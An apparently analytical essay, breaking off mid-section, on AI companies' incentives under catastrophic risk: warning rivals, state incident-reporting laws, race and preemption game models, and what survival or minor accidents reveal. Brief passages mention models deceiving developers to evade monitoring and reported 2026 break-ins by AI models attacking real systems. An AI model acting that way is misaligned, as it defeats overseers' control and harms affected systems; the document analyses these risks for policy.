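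A company that hides a danger from its rival could also suffer from the resulting catastrophe. Suppose the company's business is worth $100 billion, and the rival's project has a 2% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that would destroy that business. If a warning would stop the project, staying silent costs the company an expected $2 billion a year, so silence is profitable only if the commercial advantage is worth more than that. A company that counts only its own losses would therefore be most likely to warn rivals about the gravest dangers and to keep quiet about those that mainly threaten other people.

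This assumes that a warning would make the rival stop. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. In its model, several players choose how tightly to restrict a technology, and the chance of a catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions. A player with tighter restrictions becomes less competitive without reducing that chance, so in equilibrium all players choose equally loose restrictions. Whether they can sustain a given level of restriction depends on the player that values winning most.

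Polborn's argument suggests that a warning is useful only if it changes the plans of the boldest developer, although the players in his model have no private findings. A company that expects that developer to carry on regardless gains no safety by warning others. It also has little reason to hold back, and may continue work that it knows to be dangerous.

A rival might also suspect a trick, because the company giving the warning would benefit if others stopped. The company could answer this suspicion by showing its evidence. But proof of a dead end is useful to a rival only as a warning, while proof that a training method is dangerous may also show that the method is powerful and how to use it. The company might then help its rival build what it had warned about. An outside body that could check the evidence without passing on the method would avoid this problem.

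### Who should hear about an accident

If companies won't volunteer bad news, a regulator has to decide what to publish. Knoepfle and Salmi advise publishing bad news at once and delaying good news. The prospect of hearing bad news makes people wait, so a planner could get them to invest sooner by withholding it. But Knoepfle and Salmi prove that no such policy can get more bad news to later investors by any given date than immediate publication would. Delaying good news works better because it leads people to invest earlier, which brings any harm to light sooner. Nobody is worse off than under full disclosure, and the more patient investors, who move later, are better off.

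These investors don't compete with one another, and the planner publishes everything to everyone. *Breaking Bad News* (Meyer-ter-Vehn and Board, 2025) shows that sharing bad news with only some of the players can backfire when people decide in turn whether to use a new product. Suppose three companies, A, B and C, decide in that order whether to adopt a training method that is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each adopts only if the chance of the method being safe is above its own threshold, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A dangerous method causes an accident at every company that adopts it. The companies can see accidents but not who has adopted.

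If C sees only B's accidents and B sees nothing, C has a 50% chance of learning that a dangerous method is dangerous. If B can see A's accidents, that chance falls to 33%, because B won't try the method after A has an accident, which leaves C with nobody to observe.

The effect reverses if C can also see A. Letting B see A's accidents then raises C's chance from 75% to 83%. If A has an accident, C needs no further evidence. If A doesn't, B becomes more willing to adopt, and C can learn from B's experience. Meyer-ter-Vehn and Board use this logic to prove that full transparency is best for every participant when accidents are the only news and a single accident is conclusive.

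The conclusion is less firm for AI. If safe methods also cause accidents often enough, C may prefer that B not see A's accidents. Publishing accidents can also leave some participants worse off if they see other things about one another, such as who has adopted. When the news is about successes instead of accidents, C would do best if it saw everything and the others saw nothing, since a lack of success at A would discourage B from trying. The warning about partial sharing may still be useful. If two AI companies agree to exchange accident reports privately, a third that relied on watching one of them could learn less than before.

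### What California and New York require

Both states have passed laws that oblige developers of the most advanced AI models to report some accidents. The text of the Californian law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- death or injury resulting from someone gaining access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), altering them or stealing them
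- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage in one of several specified ways
- death or injury caused by loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows this list, including the clause on deception (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*).

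The laws differ most in their deadlines. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York gives them 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's December 2025 memo, which counts the 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. On that reading, a developer that investigates slowly has longer to report.

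Many accidents that rivals could learn from fall outside these definitions. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 probably wouldn't have qualified unless someone had been hurt, the damage had been enormous or the models had deceived their own developers. The deception clause also excludes tests designed to bring out such behaviour, so a company that catches its model deceiving it in a safety test doesn't have to report this as an incident, even though its rivals may need to know the result.

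Reports of qualifying incidents go to the government, not to other developers. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, and they are exempt from the state's public records law. The office and the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but AGORA's text does not mention rival companies. In New York, the reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and are also exempt from public disclosure, according to IRMI.

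Large developers must also send both states summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments to the bill removed these assessments from its public disclosure rules and made the summaries confidential. Rivals may therefore learn nothing about a model's dangers, or even its abilities, until its developer releases it.

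From 2027, California will publish a yearly report of anonymised, combined information on incidents. A rival may wait up to a year to learn that something went wrong, and may never learn which method was responsible. In the running example, a developer working at full capacity on a dangerous project has a 39% chance of having its own accident during that year. The law also doesn't require the report to show how much risky work the companies did. If the report lists no incidents, readers won't know whether the methods are safe or whether hardly anyone has used them, which is the same problem Bonatti and Hörner's waiting developer faces.

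Developers may look harder for accidents if competitors and journalists won't hear about them, and a duty to report accidents is of little use if nobody looks for them. This is a reason for confidentiality, but a regulator could keep the company's name secret and still promptly warn other developers about the method involved.

Public reporting rules are stricter when a developer releases a model, because it must then publish a "transparency report". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' requirements for these reports as identical. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, although they may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information. Since companies mostly release models they consider safe enough, these summaries will tend to be favourable. The two states thus make developers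 publish much of their good news at once while keeping reports of accidents confidential, which is nearly the reverse of what Knoepfle and Salmi recommend.

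## What changes when one accident ruins every developer?

In the earlier examples, developers took risks partly because they could quit after the first accident. If the first accident ruins every developer, nobody is left to learn from it and quit. A developer that chooses the safe alternative is also at risk, because another developer's accident can ruin it.

### An illustration with two developers

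In this example with invented numbers, two developers each make a permanent choice between a safe alternative that pays $1 billion a year and a risky project that pays $2 billion a year. They discount the future at 5% a year. If the project is dangerous, each developer that pursues it causes a catastrophe at a hazard rate of 0.1 a year, and a catastrophe ends both developers' income. Neither developer's choice affects the other's income in any other way, so competition for customers plays no part in the results.

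An income of $2 billion a year that may end at a hazard rate h is worth 2/(0.05 + h) billion dollars today. If both developers proceed, h is 0.2 for a dangerous project and zero for a harmless one, so each can expect

40(1 - p) + 8p = 40 - 32p.

If neither developer proceeds, each has 20. If only one proceeds, it can expect 40 - 26.7p and the other can expect 20 - 13.3p.

Up to p = 0.625, the developers' joint interest favours both proceeding. Between 0.625 and 0.75, each does better by proceeding whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Above 0.75, a developer prefers to hold back if its rival does, but still prefers to proceed if its rival proceeds. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both equilibria. The payoffs, in billions of dollars, are:

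| | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer, if both hold back | 20 | 20 |
| Each developer, if both proceed | 17.6 | 11.2 |
| A developer that proceeds alone | 21.3 | 16 |
| A developer that holds back alone | 10.7 | 8 |

If both developers are holding back and p = 0.7, one that proceeds alone gains $1.3 billion and costs its rival $9.3 billion. At p = 0.9, proceeding alone would cost it $4 billion, so it does not want to go first. But if it expects its rival to proceed, it gains $3.2 billion by proceeding too.

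If a catastrophe ruined only the developer that caused it, each developer would stop at p = 0.75 whatever the other did, and that would also be the best joint cut-off. When one catastrophe ruins both, the best joint cut-off falls to 0.625. But a developer with an active rival never stops, whatever the value of p, because it has less future income to protect. If the project is certainly dangerous, a developer's safe income is worth $20 billion when its rival holds back and only $6.7 billion when the rival doesn't. In the second case, doubling the income is worth the extra risk.

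A greater danger would not change this, since 2/(r + 2λ) is larger than 1/(r + λ) for any hazard rate λ. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds that in a race with a single winner, a catastrophe that hits winner and loser alike deters neither, however large it is. In the illustration, though, the result depends on how much the risky project pays. If it paid $1.5 billion a year instead of $2 billion, a developer would hold back even if its rival was active once p exceeded about 0.94, and restraint would be the only equilibrium. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two countries deciding whether to pause work on AI far more capable than people. It likewise finds that, depending on the conditions, both pause out of self-interest, pausing requires trust, or both race for fear of being overtaken.

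When one accident ruins every developer, adding developers lowers the joint cut-off, from 0.75 for one developer to 0.625 for two and about 0.53 for ten, because each extra project makes the same catastrophe likely to come sooner and the information helps nobody. When accidents were survivable, adding developers raised the cut-off.

A developer whose rival is sure to continue would have no reason to wait, even if it could change its mind later. It would learn something from each year without an accident, but it prefers to proceed at every value of p, so what it learned could not change its plans.

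### An unknown threshold

The illustration treats danger as a yes-or-no question about a whole project. Developers may instead believe that AI is safe up to some point and ruinous beyond it, without knowing where that point is. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds*, studies this kind of danger in shared natural resources. In one of his examples, several users share a freshwater reservoir that rain refills every year. If their total use in any year exceeds a threshold, saltwater gets in and spoils the reservoir for good. The users know that their current total is safe because nothing has gone wrong so far. Each year, each user decides how much more to take, and then they all find out whether the new total was safe.

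Fudenberg and Koh note that the known, rising hazard in *Racing to Ruin* can also be read as the risk that the technology crosses an unknown threshold and triggers a disaster.

Diekert proves that it is best to experiment at most once, both for a single owner and for rivals in what he calls the "cautious" equilibrium. The chance of crossing the threshold on the way to a given higher level is the same in one step or ten, because users don't learn from a safe step how much further they can go. They may as well take one step and have the benefits early. If they are unwilling to go further today, they will be unwilling tomorrow, when they will know nothing new about how far is safe. An earlier version, *Threatening Thresholds* (2015), compares the users to people walking towards a cliff in pitch darkness, who gain nothing by splitting a given distance into several steps.

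The size of the step depends on what the users already have. With a valuable safe level, they have little to gain from expanding and a lot to lose. In Diekert's worked example, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the reservoir's full capacity, which is 1. A user's benefit is the square root of its consumption, and next year's benefits count for 80% of this year's. Starting from a safe level s, N rivals in the cautious equilibrium raise their total use by

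(0.2N + 0.8 - (0.2N + 2.4)s) / 2.4,

or by nothing if this is negative, and never beyond full capacity. A cooperating group of any size behaves like a single owner (N = 1). The formula gives these chances of ruining the reservoir:

| Safe level at the start | Cooperating group | Two rivals | Ten rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 33% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 13% | 21% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 6% | 72% |
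| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 0.7, even ten rivals avoid the risk, because the threat of ruin is enough to restrain them without an enforceable agreement. At 0.5, they accept a 50% chance of ruin that a cooperating group would refuse. At 0.2, they use the whole reservoir in the first year, which is certain to destroy it.

The rivals go too far because each keeps all of the extra water it takes this year, while everyone shares the risk. A successful experiment also raises the safe level for everybody, but each user counts only its own share of that benefit, which discourages experimentation. Diekert can't rule out that this leads to too little experimentation in some cases. In the worked example, this second effect is weaker than the first, and more users always mean a larger total step.

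An "aggressive" equilibrium also exists at every starting level. If all the others are about to drain the reservoir, a user can't save it by holding back and might as well take its share. Mutual racing in the two-developer illustration is the same kind of equilibrium, and whether players end up in it depends on what they expect of one another. Diekert calculates that with ten users, caution can still be the better choice for a user who sees a 50% chance that all the others will be aggressive, if the safe level is high enough. In the illustration, a developer should hold back if it puts the chance that its rival will proceed below 56% when p = 0.9, or below 21% when p = 0.8.

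For AI, this suggests that companies earning good money from existing systems have more reason to stop than companies that are far behind. Diekert assumes that all users are identical, so he doesn't solve the case where they differ. But if the threshold depends on the most advanced system rather than on everyone's total, a company with little to lose could cross it alone.

### Why exploration might be gradual

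Diekert concedes that few real resources show a single jump followed by either collapse or stability. AI companies don't follow that pattern either, since they release one somewhat better model after another. One explanation is that they can't take large steps. If Diekert's cooperating group starts at 0.2, it would like to go straight to 0.4. If it can add only 0.05 a year, it takes four steps and stops slightly lower, at about 0.39, because each safe step leaves it with more to lose. The group moves gradually only because its steps are limited, and a shortage of chips could have the same effect on AI developers.

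Small steps can also make sense when the damage depends on how far past the threshold the players go. If a company expected a slight overshoot to cause a manageable accident and a large one to cause a disaster, it would have a reason to advance gradually. Diekert shows that this effect has to be strong for small steps to make sense. In one example, the reservoir stops refilling after the threshold is crossed, but the users can still consume what is left. If next year's benefits count for 95% as much as this year's, a single owner explores in several steps, while two rivals take only one. The rivals explore gradually only if that figure is about 99.8% or more.

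Users do not take smaller steps when the harm from crossing the threshold is delayed. Saltwater might take years to reach the wells, but the users learn that they have crossed the threshold only when it arrives, so they can't use the delay to test one level after another. The delay does make experimenting more attractive, because any loss comes later. If an AI catastrophe could develop slowly, a few months without visible harm after a release would likewise be weak evidence that the release was safe.

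### If only the player that crosses is ruined

In *A revision game of experimentation on a common threshold* (Chen, 2020), players also search for an unknown threshold, but only the one who crosses it leaves the game. At random times, each player gets a chance to lower its "action", which saves it money. If the action falls below the threshold, the player has a costly breakdown. The action could stand for what an AI company spends on safety checks. A company that cuts too far fails, and its surviving rivals learn not to cut as far.

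Each player would therefore like somebody else to go first, and free-riding returns. Players lower their actions gradually and, if nobody has a breakdown, converge to a fixed level. Adding players slows them down, whereas in Diekert's worked example it makes them bolder.

Patience also has opposite effects in the two models, making Diekert's users explore less and Chen's players eventually explore further. This is probably because the gains and losses arrive at different times. Users of Diekert's reservoir get this year's extra water even if taking it ruins the supply, so the risk appeals most to impatient users. Chen's players suffer the loss from a breakdown as soon as it happens, but if they avoid one they have lower costs for years, so patient players have more reason to explore.

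Chen extends the model to breakdowns that also cause collateral damage. The other players then benefit from what one player's experiment reveals, but may suffer if it goes wrong. AI accidents vary in how much they harm rivals. A faulty product that loses its maker customers is close to Chen's basic model, and rivals can safely wait and watch. The more an accident would harm rivals, the less waiting protects them.

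### What survival can teach

Developers that proceed and survive learn from the absence of a catastrophe. In the two-developer illustration, if both proceed at p = 0.7 and five years pass without a catastrophe, p falls to 0.46, which is low enough for their joint interest to favour continuing. But the chance of ruin during those five years was 44%, and the survivors have learned only that they can continue what they were already doing.

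Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that survival tells us less about risk than it seems to, because nobody can look back on a catastrophe that left no observers. They conclude that estimates based on the historical record systematically understate such risks. If they are right, an AI company can't take comfort from the absence of a catastrophe, because it would not have survived one.

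The argument rests on a calculation of the kind found in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). Suppose each century has an 18% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and humanity has a 50% chance of surviving each eruption. About 10% of the centuries that humanity survives would then contain an eruption. To survivors who took their own history at face value, the risk would seem to be about 10% rather than 18%.

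Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this effect but argues that it is only half of the story. Humanity is more likely to last a long time if eruptions are rare, so the fact that it has lasted is itself evidence for a low rate. Let P be the chance of an eruption in each century and Q the chance of surviving one. The probability of a particular history of n centuries with k eruptions, all of them survived, is

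P^k · (1 - P)^(n - k) · Q^k.

The need to survive enters only through the last factor, which doesn't contain P and so doesn't affect which value of P fits best. The rest is the formula for a coin that has landed heads k times in n tosses. The two effects therefore cancel out, and the value of P that best fits the record is k/n, the observed frequency.

Thomas compares the mistake with survivorship bias. A researcher who seeks out ten hundred-year-olds on a Mediterranean diet learns little about the diet from the fact that none has died of a heart attack. The evidence would be good if the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached a hundred. People reasoning about their own survival may be closer to the second case.

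Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) makes a similar point about an imaginary planet where the colour of the sky depends on past catastrophes. Across many simulated histories, those that end with a blue sky are a biased sample. But inhabitants who already have the historical record learn nothing more about the risk from seeing a blue sky. In the real argument, people who have the historical record likewise learn nothing more about the risk from the fact that they survived.

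These replies seem right, but the AI record is still not very reassuring, partly because it is short. A technology with a 10% chance of catastrophe each year would go four years without one about two times in three, so four uneventful years lower p only from 0.5 to 0.4. Most of the record also comes from weaker systems than the ones developers are about to build.

When the threshold is unknown, having survived so far can be a reason to stop. In Diekert's worked example, expanding use from 0.5 to 0.55 carries a 10% chance of ruin. Users who have safely reached 0.75 face a 20% chance if they take another step of the same size, because the threshold must lie in the smaller range that remains. Knowing that 0.75 is safe helps them only if they stay there.

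### What smaller accidents can teach

Developers can learn about the risk of a catastrophe from smaller accidents that have the same causes. In Thomas's supervolcano example, every eruption could have been fatal, so we can learn how often humanity runs the risk from the eruptions it survived. The hazard rate of a catastrophe is the rate of accidents multiplied by the chance that an accident becomes fatal. If AI systems escaped their developers' control three times a year, and each escape had a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe, the hazard rate would be 3% a year.

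That 1% is hard to estimate. Thomas assumes that the chance of surviving an eruption is known, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI, and surviving a few accidents is weak evidence of what it is. The chance of surviving six accidents in a row would be 94% if each had a 1% chance of becoming a catastrophe, and still 53% if each had a 10% chance. Counting accidents shows how often things go wrong, but to find out how close each accident came to disaster, investigators would have to work out what stopped it and whether the same thing would have stopped a more capable system.

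Warnings from minor accidents can be very valuable when those accidents share causes with catastrophes. Suppose that in the two-developer illustration a dangerous project also causes minor accidents, at a rate of 0.5 a year for each active developer, while a harmless one never does. Both developers agree to stop for good at the first accident. Five times out of six, a dangerous project then causes a minor accident before it can cause a catastrophe. The value of proceeding with a dangerous project rises from $8 billion to $17.6 billion for each developer, and the joint cut-off rises from 0.625 to 0.89. If the minor accidents were unrelated to the larger danger, the cut-off would stay at 0.625.

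The gain from the warning depends on both developers stopping. After the warning they know the project is dangerous, which puts them in the range where it is an equilibrium for both to stop and also for both to race. If each expects the other to continue, both continue and the gain is lost.

Repairs can also make warnings rarer without making a catastrophe less likely. Closing the internet connection behind the 2026 break-ins by Anthropic's models prevents similar accidents, but may not fix whatever led the models to attack real systems. In the illustration, suppose a repair cuts minor accidents from 0.5 to 0.1 a year for each developer and leaves the hazard rate of a catastrophe unchanged. A warning then comes before a catastrophe only half the time. The joint cut-off falls from 0.89 to 0.75, so the developers should be less willing to proceed, even though they would see fewer accidents.

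Diekert leaves open whether the threat of ruin would still restrain players who could locate the threshold without crossing it. His results for a known threshold suggest that the threat could restrain them better. Ten players who start at a safe level of 0.3 and don't know the threshold have an 88% chance of ruin even in the cautious equilibrium. If they knew the threshold, stopping at it would be an equilibrium wherever it lay above 0.3. But draining the reservoir would also be an equilibrium, so each player would still need to trust the others to stop.

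## When does fear of coming second outweigh the reasons to wait?

Trusting a rival to stop is harder if the first company to release a product gains something that the second cannot. In the examples so far, a company's income did not depend on who released first. When it does, a company may release earlier than it would like in order to beat its rival. Economists call this preemption, and it can eliminate the gains from waiting even when the technology is harmless.

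### Why rivals keep moving earlier

Suppose two companies could each launch the same new product. A launch costs $10 billion today, and the cost falls at a rate of 20% a year. The first to launch wins business worth $8 billion, while the second ends up with $2 billion after its own costs. Both discount the future at 5% a year. In today's money, a launch after t years is worth

exp(-0.05t)·(8 - 10·exp(-0.2t))

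to the leader and 2·exp(-0.05t) to the follower.

A company that was certain of going first would wait about nine years, until a launch cost only $1.6 billion. Leading would then bring it $6.4 billion, or $4.0 billion in today's money. But a rival that expected this would launch the day before, because following would bring only $2 billion. The first company would then plan to launch a day before that, and so on. They stop moving the date earlier at about two and a half years, when a launch still costs $6 billion and the leader and the follower each gain $2 billion. Together the companies make $3.5 billion in today's money, compared with $5.3 billion if one of them had gone first after nine years.

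In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) showed that the threat of preemption equalises the payoffs of leader and follower when there are two firms, though not always when there are more. If a firm gains little by going first, however, both can adopt the technology late and at the same time. For example, if a rival could match a company's launch within weeks, launching early would gain the company only a few weeks of extra sales, and both would have to pay for an expensive launch sooner.

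### What waiting is worth

Waiting is more valuable if a company expects to learn something. Suppose a product costs $8 billion to launch and is equally likely to be worth $15 billion or $5 billion, and the company will learn which in a year. Launching today has an expected gain of $2 billion. A company that waits can drop the product if it turns out to be worth only $5 billion, so it has an even chance of gaining $7 billion, which is worth about $3.2 billion today at a 10% discount rate. Waiting is still better if the chance that a rival takes the whole market during that year is below about 37%.

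*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) models two firms with competing research projects, each weighing the value of waiting against the risk of being preempted. In one type of equilibrium, fear of preemption makes waiting less valuable, and one firm invests before the other. In the other type, each firm holds back because its own investment would start a patent race. Both then invest at the same time, later than a lone firm would and later than they would if they cooperated.

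### Does a shared loss cancel out?

A company that might cause a catastrophe would seem to have a further reason to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that it doesn't if the catastrophe would hit leader and follower alike. Suppose the first company to release a powerful AI system pays a cost I, and the system is safe with probability q. A safe system is worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. An unsafe one costs each company D. The payoffs are then

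leader: (1 - S)qV - (1 - q)D - I

follower: SqV - (1 - q)D.

As in the launch example, the companies bring their dates forward until the two are equal. The term (1 - q)D appears in both, so it cancels, and the condition becomes

V = I / ((1 - 2S)q).

With I = $10 billion, q = 0.8 and no prize for the follower, leading is better than following once V exceeds $12.5 billion, whatever the value of D. But the leader expects to lose money unless V is above $137.5 billion if D is $500 billion, or above $262.5 billion if D is $1 trillion. The paper calls the range of V between $12.5 billion and this higher threshold the "suicide region". For instance, with V at $100 billion and D at $500 billion, the leader expects to lose $30 billion and the follower $100 billion.

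The algebra is correct, but it compares leading with following on the same date. A company can also compare releasing its system today with releasing it later. The paper assumes that q rises with time spent on safety research. Suppose V is again $100 billion and another year of research would raise q from 0.8 to 0.9. If both companies wait, one will release its system next year, and each is equally likely to be first. In billions of dollars, a company whose rival waits can expect 70 - 0.2D if it releases today and 40 - 0.1D if it waits too, so it prefers to wait if D is above $300 billion. If it sees an even chance that the rival will release today, it prefers to wait only if D is above $650 billion. D makes no difference only if the company is sure that the rival will release today.

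The length of the wait matters too. If the companies could move every week instead of every year, a week's research would raise q by only about 0.2 percentage points. Each company would then risk losing the lead for very little extra safety. Even a company that expected its rival to wait would wait only if D were above about $18 trillion. The cancellation claim is therefore nearly right when rivals can move quickly and safety improves slowly.

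The claim also assumes that somebody will release the system. If neither company does, both get zero, which is better than the leader's expected loss of $30 billion. A company that expects its rival to stay out will stay out too, unless V is above $137.5 billion. This threshold rises with D. The paper makes the same point about nuclear weapons. A state that refrains from a first strike survives if the other side also refrains, so the more destructive a war would be, the more it deters a first strike.

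According to the paper, the AI race has already begun and each side should take its rival's acceleration for granted. The paper contrasts this with a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), which models the choice before a race begins. In that study, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of going first. The two results are compatible because they start from different expectations about the rival. The paper also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious accident short of catastrophe, would not slow the race by itself, but this follows only if each company remains sure that the other will carry on.

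A follower might still be able to prevent the loss, for example by helping to contain the leader's accident. If both companies were equally able to do this, the loss would be less likely but would still cancel out of the comparison between leading and following. It would not cancel if a company trusted itself more than its rival to prevent the loss. Suppose a company believes that, as follower, it could prevent half of the catastrophes its rival might cause, but that its rival could prevent none of those the company might cause. With V at $100 billion, the company would rather follow than lead if D were above $700 billion.

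It is more worrying if a company believes its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its system is five percentage points more likely to be safe, and D, the loss from a catastrophe, is $500 billion. Going first is then worth an extra $25 billion to the company. A release costs $10 billion, so it would race even if winning earned it nothing. The paper calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so the companies that worry most about catastrophe, and about their rivals' standards, have the strongest reason to hurry.

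Sharing the prize slows the race. If the follower gets a quarter of it, the value of V at which leading becomes attractive doubles from $12.5 billion to $25 billion. The follower's share would have to be about 48% to make the companies as cautious as a planner who counted both companies' losses.

### Release now or test first

In the models so far, the winner takes most of the prize and a company learns nothing from its rival's release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) relaxes both assumptions. Its model has two companies and two periods. Each company can release its AI system in the first period, or spend that period on beta testing and decide in the second whether to release it.

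A system is dangerous with probability p. A dangerous system causes an accident as soon as the company releases it. Everyone then knows it is dangerous, and the company can withdraw it without further harm. Choi and colleagues call such an accident catastrophic because it may do great damage to society, but the companies survive it, so it is closer to a battery fire than to a disaster that ruins them all.

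The dangers are correlated, because many AI systems derive from a small number of underlying models and may share their flaws. If ρ is the correlation, both systems are safe with probability

(1 - p)² + ρp(1 - p).

At p = 0.6, this is 16% if the systems are independent and 40% if they are perfectly correlated.

A safe system always passes its beta test, while a dangerous one fails with probability β. If the prior probability of danger is p = 0.6 and β = 0.9, a system that passes still has a 13% chance of being dangerous. Test results stay private, but everyone sees what happens after a release.

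The last ingredient is the first-mover advantage. If one company releases a safe system in the first period and the other follows in the second, the first keeps a share k of the market, where k is more than half. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect this in AI: users supply data that improves a product, a company can use its best model to help build the next one, and customers find it hard to switch. They acknowledge that other economists consider the data advantage weaker where companies can't keep the data to themselves or soon learn all they can from it.

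In most of the analysis, the two periods count equally and a dangerous system costs as much as a safe one earns, say $1 billion a period for the whole market. If both companies are in the market, each takes half of the profit or loss.

A lone company with a 90% reliable test would release its system at once if p was below 0.53, test it first if p was between 0.53 and 0.91, and never release it if p was higher. If the test caught fewer than half of dangerous systems, the company would ignore it and release the system at once if p was below two thirds, and otherwise never. When p is above 0.5, an early release is an experiment that the company expects to lose from.

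### A race, a fear and a free ride

Competition can change this choice in three ways, all of which can occur at p = 0.6. Suppose the systems are perfectly correlated, so that both are safe or both are dangerous. The paper's formulas give these expected profits for one company, in millions of dollars:

| | Leader keeps 90%, test catches 90% | Leader keeps 80%, test catches 90% | Leader keeps 60%, test catches 75% |
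|---|---|---|---|
| Both release now | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Both test first | 143 | 143 | 69 |
| It releases alone | 160 | 120 | 40 |
| It waits while its rival releases | 40 | 80 | 160 |

The first column illustrates how the figures are calculated. If both companies release now, there is a 60% chance that each loses $500 million and a 40% chance that each earns $500 million in both periods, for an average gain of $100 million each. If both test first, each has a 40% chance of earning $500 million in the second period, or $200 million on average, but also loses an expected $57 million because its test may miss the danger. A company that releases its system alone expects to lose $200 million in the first period. It then has a 40% chance of earning $900 million in the second, or $360 million on average, while its rival has a 40% chance of earning the remaining $100 million.

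In the first column, each company does better by releasing now, whatever the other does. Both therefore release now and earn $100 million each, but each would earn $143 million if both tested first. Choi and colleagues define a "race to the bottom" as a case like this, where both release early even though their joint profit would be highest if neither did.

In the second column, the leader's advantage is smaller, and a company whose rival waits also prefers to wait. But if it expects the rival to release, it prefers to release too, because the $100 million from releasing is better than the $80 million from waiting. It is therefore an equilibrium for both companies to wait, and also for both to release. The second equilibrium is a race driven by fear of missing out. A rival's release makes releasing more attractive because the two companies then split the first period's expected loss, at $100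 million each, whereas a company that released alone would bear the whole $200 million.

In the third column, being first is worth little and the test is worse. Each company would like the other to release its system, since a rival's release is a perfect test that costs nothing. Waiting is better whatever the rival does, so neither releases and each earns $69 million instead of $100 million. This is free-riding again, and Choi and colleagues call the result "insufficient entry". One release would be enough, because with perfect correlation a second reveals nothing new, and the companies' joint profit is $200 million either way.

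### Better tests, greater danger and similar systems

One might expect better tests to calm a race. The next table keeps p at 0.6 and the correlation perfect, and varies the test:

| Dangerous systems the test catches | Best for the two jointly | If the leader keeps 60% | If the leader keeps 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Release | One releases | Both release |
| 75% | Release | Neither releases | Both release |
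| 84% | Test first | Neither releases | Both release |
| 90% | Test first | Neither releases | Both release, or neither does |

When the leader keeps 80%, the companies release early whether the test is at 75% or 84%. Early release is sensible at 75%, but at 84% it is a race to the bottom because both would do better to wait. Improving the test to 90% lets them avoid the race, but only if each expects the other to wait. When the leader keeps 60%, the improvement from 75% to 84% makes the companies' reluctance to release the right choice for both. Choi and colleagues find more generally that better tests can make either distortion more or less likely.

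The level of danger, p, has a more regular effect. With an 80% share for the leader and a 90% reliable test, both companies release early up to p = 0.55, which is also best for them jointly. From 0.55 to 0.59 they race to the bottom, releasing early although waiting would be better for them jointly. From 0.59 to 0.62 they race only if they fear missing out, and above 0.62 they both wait. With a 60% share and a 75% reliable test, the companies free-ride instead of racing. Neither releases when p is between 0.58 and 0.64, although a release would be best for them jointly.

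Across all possible tests and correlations, Choi and colleagues find three regimes as p rises above 0.5. A race to the bottom can occur up to p = 2k/(2k + 1), which is 0.62 when the leader keeps 80%. Insufficient entry can occur from there up to about 0.73. Above that, the danger is so great that neither company would release early, whether they compete or cooperate. This sequence assumes that companies facing two equilibria end up in the better one. Otherwise, fear of missing out can also cause a race in the middle regime.

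Similarity between the systems can favor either waiting or releasing early. If tests are perfect, a company has nothing to learn from its rival, so similarity matters only for competition. A lead is worth having only if the rival will also have a safe product to sell. Suppose each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe (p = 0.55) and the leader keeps 90%. The chance that both systems are safe is 20% if they are independent and 45% if they are perfectly correlated. With a correlation below about 0.19, each company releases early only if it expects the other to. Above that, each releases early whatever the other does.

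If tests are imperfect, similarity also makes a rival's experience more informative. Suppose p = 0.6 and a test catches 90% of dangerous systems. A company's system has passed, but its rival's has caused an accident. With a correlation of 0.5, the company puts the chance that its own system is dangerous at 29% and releases it anyway. With a correlation of 0.9, the chance is 71% and the company doesn't release it. The company has a reason to wait and see what happens to its rival only in the second case. In *Breakdowns*, where every project was equally dangerous and there were no private tests, developers always had this reason.

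Companies may wait even if their systems have nothing in common. A rival that releases a dangerous system has to withdraw it, which leaves the market to the company that waited. This incentive to wait can also cause insufficient entry, but mainly when going first brings almost no advantage. The race to the bottom is the more robust result. When Choi and colleagues assume that competition also lowers profits slightly, for example by lowering prices, the companies race over a wider range of conditions.

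All these comparisons are with what would be best for the companies jointly. If an accident would do enough harm to other people, and the two periods count about equally, society is best off when neither company releases early. Making companies liable for more of the harm would bring their joint interest closer to society's, but each would still want to get ahead of the other.

### If both companies pay for the accident

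In Choi and colleagues' model, a company that keeps its system off the market loses nothing from its rival's accident. The table can show what happens when it does lose something, which also tests the cancellation claim when companies can wait, test and learn.

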